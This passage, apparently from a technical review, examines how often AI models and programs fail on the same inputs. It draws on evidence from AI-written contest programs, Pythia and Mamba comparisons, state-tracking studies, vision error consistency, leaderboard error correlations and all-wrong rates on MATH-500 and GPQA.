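This measure shows a larger improvement than majority voting does, because a trio fails if any of its three pairs fails. In the launch interceptor data, two randomly chosen versions both failed on about 57 inputs on average, so R would be nearly 7, while voting among the same versions reduced failures by a factor of three. A one-out-of-two system also needs a safe response when its programs disagree, as a reactor has.

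The researchers raised the reliability of each pool of programs by removing the worst ones step by step, then compared pools with the same average failure rate. These are two of their comparisons:

| Problem | Single failure rate | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

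In both cases, a human program and an AI program made a better pair than two human programs or two AI programs. For 3n+1, the reason is clear. The program receives two numbers and examines every number between them. About 43% of human programs failed on each of 3,725 of the 5,000 tests. The first number is larger than the second in exactly 3,725 tests, so the people who wrote the failing programs probably assumed that the smaller number would come first. Programs written by the commercial AI models failed on those tests only about 2.5% of the time.

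The very large ratios need more caution. Almeida and colleagues warn that as a pool shrinks, one remaining type of fault can inflate the result. Several of their ratios also match the number of flawless programs in the pool almost exactly:

| Pool | Flawless programs | Reported R |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and Factorials, human | 2,091 | 2,093 |
| Factors and Factorials, AI | 1,205 | 1,206 |
| Factors and Factorials, human, C only | 896 | 897 |
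| Factors and Factorials, AI, C only | 383 | 384 |
| 3n+1, AI | 11,503 | about 11,500 |
| 3n+1, AI, C++ only | 3,848 | 3,850 |

This happens when almost no faulty programs remain. Suppose only one program in a pool of N ever fails, with probability q. The average failure rate is then q/N. If the calculation allows a program to be paired with itself, as these figures imply, a pair fails only when both members are the faulty program, so the average failure rate for pairs is q/N². R then equals N, however similar or different the programs are. The human programs' apparent advantage on Factors and Factorials at this level, 2,093 against 1,206, mainly reflects a larger number of flawless submissions.

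Pairs from two different pools have no such ceiling, because no program belongs to both, and this makes mixed pairs look better by comparison. On Factovisors, excluding self-pairs would raise the figure for human pairs from 212 to about 340, not far below the 407 for mixed pairs, but would barely change the figure of 119 for AI pairs. With this correction, the benefit of adding a human program to an AI program remains, but the benefit of adding an AI program to a human one becomes quite small.

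Pairing programs reduced failures less when unreliable programs were included. Almeida and colleagues grouped the AI programs by temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At the highest temperature, pairing two AI programs reduced failures 3.5-fold on 3n+1 and 4.7-fold on Factovisors. On Factors and Factorials, it reduced them only about 1.15-fold at any temperature. Nearly every test for that problem was hard for the AI programs, perhaps because they got the required output format wrong. Pairing an AI program with a human one reduced failures about 2.3-fold on 3n+1, 15-fold on Factovisors and 8-fold on Factors and Factorials. At higher temperatures, fewer of the AI programs worked at all.

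The three experiments gave conflicting results on whether using different programming languages reduces shared failures. For 3n+1, Almeida and colleagues report that pairing an AI program in C++ with one in Java reduced failures more than 44,000-fold when single programs failed at a rate of 1 in 20,000. That is over twice the reduction expected if the programs failed independently. They conclude that asking for different languages makes models construct their solutions differently. However, the ratio comes from pools with few faulty programs left, where the absence of a few shared failures can change it enormously. The same circumcircle fault appeared in three languages, and in the 224 contest problems language mattered much less than the choice of model. A second language may help on some tasks, but these data only weakly support relying on it.

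### What the experiments varied

All three experiments changed whole models. Models from different developers differ in their training data, training method, size and often architecture, so swapping one for another cannot show which of these differences caused the result. Ron and his co-authors changed the harness as well. Even the gap between 0.27 and 0.44 comes from comparing repeated samples from one model with samples from models that differ in all these ways.

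Nogueira and colleagues deliberately included both dense and mixture-of-experts models. A dense model uses all its weights for every word, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each word through only a few of its many sub-networks. But the study compared models individually and did not test whether a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model fail together less often than two models of the same kind. Even that test would cover only a fairly small difference in architecture, because both kinds are usually transformers and use attention in much the same way.

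The 14 models that Almeida and colleagues used included a small one called Falcon Mamba, the only state-space model in the three experiments. Nearly all its programs failed every test, so the researchers discarded them before forming any pairs. The researchers suggest that AI models with different architectures share biases because they learned from overlapping collections of code. The circumcircle block fits that explanation, but the geometry may instead be hard for any author. Telling these explanations apart requires models that differ in architecture but are otherwise as similar as possible.

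## What changes when mainly the architecture changes

Two families of small language models come close to meeting that requirement. The Pythia models are transformers and the Mamba models are state-space models, but both learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text, and both divide text into tokens (words or parts of words) in the same way. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) matched them into five pairs of roughly equal size, ranging from about 130 million to 2.8 billion weights. The models in a pair also differ in some training settings and in other parts of the network, so the study compares two types of architecture and can't isolate the effect of replacing attention.

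### Facts the models never learned

Sadi and colleagues gave the two largest models 200 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions that is very hard for models of this size. Each model answered three correctly. Pythia stated a wrong fact on 187 questions, Mamba on 195, and both on 182.

Independent failures would produce the same overlap, since 187 × 195 / 200 = 182.3, so the overlap is not strong evidence that the models fail together. Two models that get almost every question wrong will mostly miss the same ones. The result does show that replacing attention didn't visibly help with facts that small models rarely learn. It can't show whether the two models would miss the same questions on a quiz where each could answer about half the questions.

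### A falsehood in the text

A second test produced more varied results. It used false versions of 111 facts, such as the capital of Australia, each placed in a text of unrelated true statements. The text had 9 or 31 lines, and the false line came at the start, in the middle or at the end, which makes 666 items for each model. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood on 650 items and the largest Mamba model on 566. Both repeated it on 560 items, only Pythia on 90, and only Mamba on 6.

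The same subtraction works for the other pairs. The table omits the smallest, whose models often failed to find the planted line at all.

| Pythia / Mamba size | Pythia repeats it | Mamba repeats it | Both repeat it | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 418 | 414 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 540 | 531 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 186 | 181 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 560 | 552 |

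The last two columns are close, but the individual totals left little room for them to differ. For the largest pair, those totals alone force an overlap of between 550 and 566. Comparing the joint failures with Mamba's own is more useful. In every row, Pythia shared more than 97% of Mamba's failures. Adding Pythia to the largest Mamba model would leave 560 joint failures, compared with 566 for Mamba alone. Adding Mamba to Pythia would help more, especially at 1.4 billion weights, where Pythia alone had 648 failures and the pair had 186 joint failures. But that gain comes from Mamba's lower failure rate, since Mamba hardly ever failed where Pythia succeeded. A comparator would not catch the shared failures either, because both models give the same planted answer.

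Architecture still mattered more here than training data. Qwen2.5-3B, a transformer of similar size from a different lineage, repeated the falsehood on about 664 items, so it and the largest Pythia model must have shared at least 648 failures, which is almost all of them. The number of shared failures fell to 560 when the architecture changed and the training data stayed the same.

Whether repeating the falsehood counts as a failure depends on what the system is for. The prompt told the models to answer using only the text, so answering "Sydney" followed the instruction. A developer building a system to summarise documents would want that answer and would count the others as failures. Scored that way, Pythia fails on 16 items and Mamba on 100, and both fail on 10, when about 2.4 would be expected if their failures were independent. For the same outputs, the overlap is about four times chance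 if repeating the falsehood counts as correct, but barely above chance if it counts as a failure.

The shared resistance probably comes from the training text. In the longer texts, Mamba models repeated false authors of well-known books only 35% of the time, compared with 67% for false capitals. Pythia also repeated false authors less often than any other type of false claim. The Pile presumably mentions Jane Austen alongside *Pride and Prejudice* so often that models of both architectures learned the link firmly.

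Mamba's extra resistance may not reflect better judgement, because the planted line may fade from its fixed-size state as the text goes on. The largest Mamba model's rate of repetition fell from 94% in the short texts to 76% in the long ones, while Pythia's fell only from just under 100% to 96%. The researchers checked that the Mamba models could find a planted line when they hadn't already learned the fact, and the largest did so in 7 of 8 cases with long texts. They accept that it might still read the line less reliably when the line competes with something it has learned.

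None of these models had more than about 3 billion weights, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The 666 items are six versions of 111 facts, so they provide less information than 666 separate questions. Each size had only one Mamba model, and the Mamba models' rates on the longer texts ranged from 29% to 76% with no steady trend. Part of any gap may therefore be due to chance in a single training run.

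### Why similar features do not settle the question

Another way to compare architectures is to look inside the models. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) examined a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a Pythia model with 70 million. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Ideally, each feature is active for only one recognisable thing, such as a time of day in a table.

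They ran Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and looked for the Pythia feature that best matched each Mamba feature. They measured overlap as the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is. By their criterion, 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features had a match. They concluded that the two architectures form nearly the same concepts and differ only slightly, mostly in how they handle formatting.

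The data support a much weaker claim. Nagaraj and colleagues set the criterion at an overlap above 0.35 after seeing the results, and the best match reached only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.41 means that each is inactive on about 42% of the tokens where the other is active. The researchers also had no baseline for chance, as they acknowledge. Two unrelated features each active on 52% of tokens would pass the threshold. They also compared each Mamba feature with 32,768 Pythia features, which makes a good match easier to find. An earlier study they cite found broad similarity with a different measure, so their general conclusion may be right, but this experiment adds little evidence for it.

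Even a close match between features would not prove that the models fail together. Both models in the planted-falsehood test may well have features for Canberra and Sydney, but their answers depend on how later layers weigh the line in the text against the fact from training. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that in simple linear networks, later layers can change what the network does while the earlier representations stay the same.

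*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), however, reports that networks with almost identical representations nearly always have similar accuracy. But an overlap of 0.41 is far from almost identical, and two networks with the same accuracy can still fail on different inputs. The paper also reports that networks with quite different representations often performed equally well. In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) tried to make vision networks fail differently by training them to have dissimilar internal representations. This made the networks' errors only slightly less consistent with each other, so different representations don't guarantee different failures either.

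### Where architectures find different inputs hard

State tracking gives a clearer case, because theory predicts which inputs each architecture should find difficult. For example, a model might read a series of moves that rearrange a row of cups and have to report the final order. The same problem arises in programs that repeatedly swap the values of variables.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing a token. It can look back at every move, but it can't apply a long series of them in order. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) found that Mamba, a state-space model, only slightly outperformed a standard transformer on the version with five objects, even though Mamba updates a state after every move.

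*M²RNN* (2026) explains part of the reason, which can be seen in an even simpler task, parity, where a model must decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. A model could start with the number 1 and multiply it by −1 each time it reads a 1, and the final sign would give the answer. Mamba normally multiplies its state only by positive numbers, so the sign can never flip. Versions that allow negative multipliers can learn the task.

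*Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) found a further division among models that update a state. The researchers trained small models on sequences of up to 60 moves and tested them on up to 1,000. The table gives the longest sequence on which the best two-layer model of each kind was at least 90% accurate.

| Model | Parity | Order of three objects |
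|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 60 | did not learn it |
| Mamba with negative multipliers | 1,000 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1,000 | 200 |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first three models update their state h to ah + b. Chung and colleagues proved that such an update cannot correct its own errors. Suppose a model stores two states as 0 and 1, and a series of moves should leave the state unchanged. An update ah + b that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 must have a = 1 and b = 0. It also keeps 0.1 at 0.1, so a small error stays in the state and later errors add to it. A nonlinear update can keep 0 and 1 in place and still pull 0.1 back towards 0. The proof does not establish how soon errors will build up, and one model of the first type did last for 1,000 moves with three objects.

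The labels "transformer" and "state-space model" are poor predictors of diversity. Transformers and ordinary Mamba models both do poorly at tracking the order of objects through long sequences of moves, while a nonlinear recurrent network can do it. Some changes within the transformer family matter more than the switch to Mamba. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a transformer with added recurrence gave the right order of five objects after 256 moves in 97% of cases. The plain transformer was right in 0.85% of cases, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers still failed when the moves were written as code, while suitable recurrent models succeeded.

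A model that is better at everything makes its partner redundant, as Mamba nearly did for Pythia. Diversity helps more when each model is better on some inputs, since that can lower the covariance between their difficulty functions. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) found such differences between Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion weights, and Olmo Hybrid, which mixes attention with recurrent layers and was trained in a similar way on closely matched data. In short made-up texts, the hybrid was better at remembering which person or object had a given property. The transformer was better at predicting which closing bracket should match an earlier opening one.

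The contrast was sharper among smaller models with 1 billion weights. A purely recurrent model predicted ordinary content words better than a transformer did when there was nothing earlier in the text to copy. But when the text repeated an earlier five-token sequence, which attention can look up directly, the recurrent model gave the correct token a probability about 10% to 18% lower than the transformer did.

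Li and Merrill measured the probability that models gave the correct next token, not how often the models failed together. Many of the differences were also small. On content words, the hybrid with 7 billion weights gave the correct token a probability only about 4% higher on average, which often won't change the model's answer.

Models can also get around a limit of their architecture. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) points out that a transformer can write out its reasoning, recording the state after each move and reading it back later. A difference between two models that answer immediately may therefore shrink or disappear when both work step by step. State tracking is still difficult for deployed systems. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state-tracking tasks into four levels of difficulty, and none of the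 hybrid and frontier models it covers could reliably solve the third level.

### Earlier evidence from image recognition

Researchers asked the same question about vision networks several years earlier, when training many different architectures on one dataset was already common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency. If two networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂, independence predicts that they will be both right or both wrong on a share of images equal to

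c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 0 means the networks agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means they always succeed and fail on the same images.

They compared 16 convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, all trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The highest κ, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 on images reduced to outlines, even though the two networks have different connections and very different depths. Networks from the same family were more consistent with each other on average, but those from different families were only slightly less so.

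They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the primate visual system, on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Its κ with the ordinary network ResNet-50 was 0.711. If each network were right half the time, a κ of 0.711 would mean that both were wrong on about 43% of images, compared with 25% if their errors were independent. On the same images, κ averaged 0.331 between pairs of people and was only about 0.07 between a person and either network.

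Like Knight and Leveson's test, this baseline treats every input as equally hard, so some consistency is expected. But if the images were simply hard for everyone, the networks should also have agreed with people. The networks shared a difficulty that people did not. They had both convolution and training data in common, so the study doesn't show which was responsible.

Later work suggests the effect may be smaller. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found an average κ of only 0.23 between networks on a different set of images, about the same as between monkeys. It attributes the high earlier values to biases in the decoders, the final stage that turns a network's internal features into a category. Networks biased towards the same few categories will make many of the same mistakes, even if their internal features differ.

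Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, came closer to separating the causes. They paired a ResNet-50 that was right on 76.2% of ImageNet test images with models that differed from it in various ways, keeping the main comparison to models between 74% and 78% accurate. For each pair, they counted the images that exactly one model got right. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂ and that share is D, both are wrong on

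(e₁ + e₂ − D) / 2

of the images. The last column below applies this formula to their published figures.

| Second model | Main change | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | new random start | 8.5% | 19.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | architecture | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | architecture | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| SimCLR | training method | 12.8% | 17.7% |
| CLIP-S | training method and data | 16.9% | 15.6% |
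| ALIGN | training method and data | 23.0% | 12.7% |

ViT-B/16 is a transformer, so its architecture is very different from ResNet-50's. Using it instead of a second ResNet-50 lowered joint failures from 19.6% to 17.3%. Using ALIGN, which learned from images and captions collected from the web, lowered them to 12.7%. Combining the two models' predictions gave an accuracy of 77.3% for two ResNet-50s, 78.9% with the transformer and 83.4% with ALIGN. Even the pair with ALIGN failed together more than twice as often as the 5.8% expected if their failures were independent.

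Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues rank five changes by how much they reduce the correlation between models' errors. From least to most, these are the random start, the training settings, the architecture, the training method and the dataset. The ranking of training method above architecture is the least secure. It rests on two models trained by a different method, and the transformer differed more from ResNet-50 than either of them did. The effect of data is also hard to isolate, because the models trained on different data usually differed in other ways too.

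Training on more data of a similar kind may not be enough to make models differ more. Another transformer, trained on a larger version of ImageNet, differed from ResNet-50 on 12.5% of images, less than ViT-B/16 did with the standard version. ALIGN had also never trained on ImageNet's labels. It chose the label whose text best fitted the image. CLIP-S, whose final stage had been fitted to ImageNet's labels, gained less. Models that learn the same labels may make the same mistakes, including any they pick up from errors in the labels.

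The researchers also compared the internal representations of ResNet-50 with those of six models and found little relation between how similar the representations were and how consistent the errors were. This is direct evidence against using similar features as a proxy for shared failures, though it comes from only six pairs of models.

Later vision studies also suggest that data matters more than architecture. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested several hundred models on pictures of objects broken into fragments. Training dataset size correlated strongly with accuracy (0.81) and explained the results better than architecture did. But this result is only about accuracy and doesn't show whether the models missed the same pictures.

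The main finding of *Ten Architectures, One Error* (Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) is that models with different architectures make many of the same errors. The study trained ten kinds of model, including a random forest, convolutional networks, a transformer and a state-space model, to identify land cover in an aerial image that records 204 wavelengths of light for each pixel. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 of 39,191 test pixels, an all-wrong rate β of 4.5%. If each model had misclassified a third of the pixels independently, the expected number misclassified by all ten would be less than one. Across five runs with different random starts, every model misclassified the same 1,156 pixels every time.

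In that first run, the models mistook one particular land-cover type for another in 83% of their wrong answers on the shared pixels. A majority vote would therefore have returned the wrong type with great confidence. The two types never occurred close enough together for a model to process both at once, and Faghih and colleagues concluded that their light spectra are too similar to tell apart. The architectures differed in accuracy by far more than repeated runs of the same model did, but not on these pixels, where the information needed for the right answer may be missing from the input.

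### Which failures a new architecture can separate

A new architecture is most likely to help with failures that depend on how a model handles its input, such as losing a detail in a long text, copying it wrongly, losing track of a changing state, or being misled by a false statement. Theory predicts that architectures differ in several of these failures, and comparisons of matched models show some of the differences. The benefit depends on which two models are paired. Mamba shares the transformer's difficulty with long sequences of moves, and planted falsehoods misled it on almost no items where Pythia resisted them.

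Failures are more likely to depend on the data than on the architecture when the training text lacks a fact or repeats a false claim, when labels are wrong, or when the input is ambiguous. An architecture cannot supply information that neither the training data nor the input contains. The vision results are consistent with this, since new data and training methods made models' failures differ more than a new architecture did. The evidence from language models is weaker, because both models almost completely failed the only matched recall test.

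It is harder to tell whether architecture affects which reasoning mistakes models share. None of the matched comparisons tested anything like the wrong circle in the 18 AI-written programs. Regressions over many released models cover more kinds of task, but those models seldom differ only in architecture. A direct test would train several transformers and several recurrent models on the same text, each from a different random start, and give them problems that they solve about half the time. If a transformer and a recurrent model failed together less often than either two transformers or two recurrent models, the architecture would be responsible.

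## How often deployed models fail together

Developers who want a second model usually pick one that already exists, so the overlap in failures between released models matters more to them than the overlap between matched research models. Leaderboards provide data on this overlap because they ask many models the same questions and record every answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg used two leaderboards. One, from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, supplied the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The other, Stanford University's Helm, supplied the answers of 71 models, including commercial ones, to 14,042 questions with four options.

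### Matching wrong answers

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average rate was 0.42 on the Hugging Face questions and 0.60 on Helm, compared with 0.127 and 0.33 if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the most extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 both missed about 22% of the questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

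A matching rate does not show how often both models fail. If two models are both wrong on the same 3% of questions and their matching rate is 0.60, they give the same wrong answer on 1.8% of all questions, and a comparator would not detect these errors. Another pair with the same matching rate could both be wrong on 30% of questions.

Tempting wrong options can raise the match rate well above what random choice would produce. If three quarters of wrong answers went to a single one of the three wrong options and the rest split evenly between the other two, two unrelated models would match at a rate of 0.59, nearly as high as the Helm average. Tieman and Markou corrected for such options and still found excess agreement of about 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the expected level and 1 is the maximum. Tempting options therefore probably explain much of the matching, but not all.

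Shared errors weaken any system in which one model checks another. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself because it marked the wrong answers they shared as correct. This effect was strongest for models from the same provider or family as the judge. The judges also underestimated the accuracy of models more accurate than themselves.

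Errors are also correlated in tasks without answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But if an error is the forecast minus the outcome, a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

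### What the architecture label records

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to find out which pairs match most often. For the Hugging Face models, the main terms were:

matching rate ≈ 0.398 + 0.076 (same architecture) + 0.066 (same company) + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above the average. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, a shared architecture label raises the predicted rate from about 0.40 to 0.47. But 0.40 is already 0.27 above the rate expected from random choice, so most of the matching occurs without a shared label. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rises by 0.05, or by 0.14 on Helm.

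The architecture label is the name of the software class that loads a model, such as LlamaForCausalLM or Qwen2ForCausalLM. Llama and Qwen2 models are both transformers and use attention in nearly the same way. They differ mostly in lineage. Many of the 349 models are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models, and a version of Qwen2.5 normally inherits both its weights and the Qwen2 label.

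The labels also record lineage imperfectly. The Llama class includes Yi, Falcon3 and DeepSeek models, which other companies trained. InternLM 2.5 appears under its own label and, in a "llamafied" version, under Llama. Several models derived from Microsoft's Phi-3 carry the Mistral label. These errors group some unrelated models together and separate some related ones, so the figure of 0.076 probably understates the effect of a shared base model.

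The study provides almost no evidence about how replacing attention affects shared failures. Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba-7B, has a Mamba label. Helm includes three versions of Jamba, which mixes attention with state-space layers, but the Helm regression has no term for architecture.

The regression is probably also less precise than reported. Its 60,726 pairs come from 349 models, so one unusual model affects 348 pairs. The published standard error of 0.001 for the architecture term appears to treat the pairs as independent observations. Tieman and Markou avoid this problem by resampling whole models to estimate uncertainty.

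*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models on questions requiring a rough numerical estimate. The errors of pairs of models had a correlation of about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

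### Why pairs cannot reveal the all-wrong rate

Matching rates and correlations describe pairs of models, but a developer with many models also needs to know how often all of them are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this all-wrong rate, β, in a pool of 67 models from 21 providers.

The rate sets a limit on what a group of models can achieve. When every model is wrong, so is any system that has to output one of their answers. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed

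1 − β.

This ceiling applies to both a majority vote and a router, a program that chooses one model to answer each query. If the best single model has accuracy a, voting or routing can raise accuracy by at most 1 − β − a. A system that writes a new answer from parts of several models' answers could in principle do better.

Chen proves that no measure based on pairs of models can determine β. The proof uses only three models, A, B and C, and four equally common questions. The table shows which models are wrong on each question in two possible groups.

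| Question | First group: wrong models | Second group: wrong models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on half of the questions, and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, the rate expected if their errors were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, but β is 0 in the first group and 0.25 in the second.

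The same table shows why a low β does not guarantee an accurate majority vote. The first group has a ceiling of 100%, but two of its three models are wrong on each of questions 2, 3 and 4, so its majority vote is right only 25% of the time. The second group has a ceiling of 75%, and its majority vote is right 75% of the time.

Eckhardt and Lee's model leads to the same conclusion. If m models are independent draws from one process, the chance that all of them fail is the average of θ(x)ᵐ over the inputs. We can estimate the averages of θ and θ² from data on pairs, but not the averages of higher powers. As m grows, θᵐ shrinks towards zero except on inputs where nearly every model fails, so β for a large pool depends almost entirely on those inputs.

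When several firms screen the same applicants with different models, it matters how often every firm rejects the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview. When the firms used language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been rejected correctly because they were a poor fit for the job.

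### Measured ceilings and what systems achieve

Chen's main test used MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with written answers. Of the 330 problems that all 67 models answered, there were 17 that every model got wrong, which gives a β of 0.052. Because 17 is a small count, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.030 to 0.081.

Chen used the pairwise failure rates to estimate how often all 67 models would fail on the same problem. He assumed that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on every problem and fails when the score is too low. The correlations between scores were chosen so that each pair of models would fail together about as often as it did in the data. In simulations, all 67 models failed together on 2.3% of problems, or between seven and eight in 330. The observed number was more than twice that.

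This calculation is easy to get wrong. Chen first used the ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong results, which understates the correlation between the hidden scores. With that figure, a simpler version of the model that uses one average correlation made β look 32 times higher than predicted. Using the proper correlation reduced the factor to about 2.5. The fuller calculation also needed an adjustment, because Chen's estimated correlations for the 67 models were not mathematically consistent with each other. The adjustment lowered the correlations slightly, which makes the excess look somewhat larger.

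The excess grew with the number of models, from none for a pair to the full factor of 2.5 for all 67. This would be expected if all the models fail on the same few problems, because such problems have a modest effect on any one pair but account for most of the joint failures in a large group.

Chen repeated the test on difficult programming problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

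| Test | Models | Questions | Missed by all | β | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 0.836 | 0.948 |
| Programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 0.825 | 0.921 |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | below 0.03 | 0.846 | 1.000 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because adding a model to a pool can lower β but never raise it. Multiple-choice questions also hide shared ignorance, because a model can guess the right answer. If 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all of them missed a question would be less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options from GPQA and asked 18 models to write their own answers, all 18 missed the same 10 of 79 questions.

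That last figure depends on how the answers are graded. Chen had five AI models judge each answer by majority vote, which gave a β of 0.127. Requiring all five judges to mark an answer correct would have raised β to 0.241, and requiring only one would have lowered it to 0.038. The judges may also share mistakes with the models they grade, so the rise from nearly zero is more certain than its size.

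Existing ways of combining models fall well short of these ceilings. From a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen formed all 455 possible trios and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate on a hard set of multiple-choice questions and 2 points less accurate on an easier mix. Chen also tried four routers on the easier mix, and none clearly beat the best single model.

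*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these correlated errors, but unequal model quality may matter just as much, as it did for the AI-written contest programs.

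Chen's results suggest that quality matters. In one test, Chen chose models of similar accuracy and compared a vote among three of them with a vote among three answers from the best one. The mixed group scored an average of 2.7 percentage points higher. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, its 2-point lead was not statistically significant.

### Could wrong answer keys explain the 17 problems?

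An all-wrong event can also mean that the answer key is wrong. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found incorrect labels in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Jake brings 6 balloons to a park and buys 3 more there. The question is how many he brought to the park, and the key lists 9. The correct answer is 6, so if every model answers correctly, the grader will mark them all wrong.

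Such mistakes are more common among the questions that most models miss. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) examined the collection of exam questions behind the Helm data. Questions that earlier reviewers had flagged for errors had an average difficulty of 1.86, compared with −0.10 for the others, on a scale where the average question is close to zero. Later benchmarks often copy faulty labels from earlier ones, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026).

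Chen guarded against this in the programming test by keeping only problems for which a known correct solution passed the grader, but reports no similar check of the MATH-500 answers. However, Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, or about three misses in 500 problems. If both tests used the same answer key, GPT-5 must have matched it on at least 14 of Chen's 17 problems. The key is therefore unlikely to be wrong on many of those problems, unless GPT-5 had memorised the wrong answers.

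The comparison also makes Chen's scores look low. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6%, even though the pool included the newer GPT-5.5, while Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists scores of 96% or more for three models. Part of the gap probably comes from the test conditions. Chen left out versions of models made for long reasoning, limited the length of answers, and had a program compare each final answer with the key.

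Automatic grading can produce all-wrong events by itself. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". If a key contains an unusual form of the right answer, a strict grader may fail every model. If nine of the 17 events had such causes, the remaining eight would give a β of about 0.024, almost exactly the value predicted from the pairs. But removing those nine problems would also lower the prediction, because they raise the correlation between every pair, so some excess might remain.

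Reading the 17 problems and the models' answers could settle much of this. *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a check on statistics exams. The researchers reviewed every multiple-choice question that no model or only one had answered correctly, and found that the answer key was wrong for two of them. The other questions were hard, or relied on an image or an earlier question that the models could not see.

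### Do stronger models fail more alike?

In the leaderboard data, when two models both get a question wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall. Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. But this matching rate covers only the questions both models get wrong, so it can rise even while the models share fewer errors.

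Suppose a test has 90 ordinary questions and 10 traps. On ordinary questions, models fail independently, and a model that fails is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. On a trap, every model picks the same wrong option. A weaker model fails half of the ordinary questions, and a stronger one fails a tenth.

| Per 100 questions | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
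| Both wrong | 32.5 | 10.9 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 17.5 | 10.3 |
| Matching rate when both are wrong | 0.54 | 0.94 |

The stronger models share fewer wrong answers but have a much higher matching rate, because they make far fewer scattered mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that questions differ in difficulty and that more accurate models may tend to give wrong answers that are nearly right.

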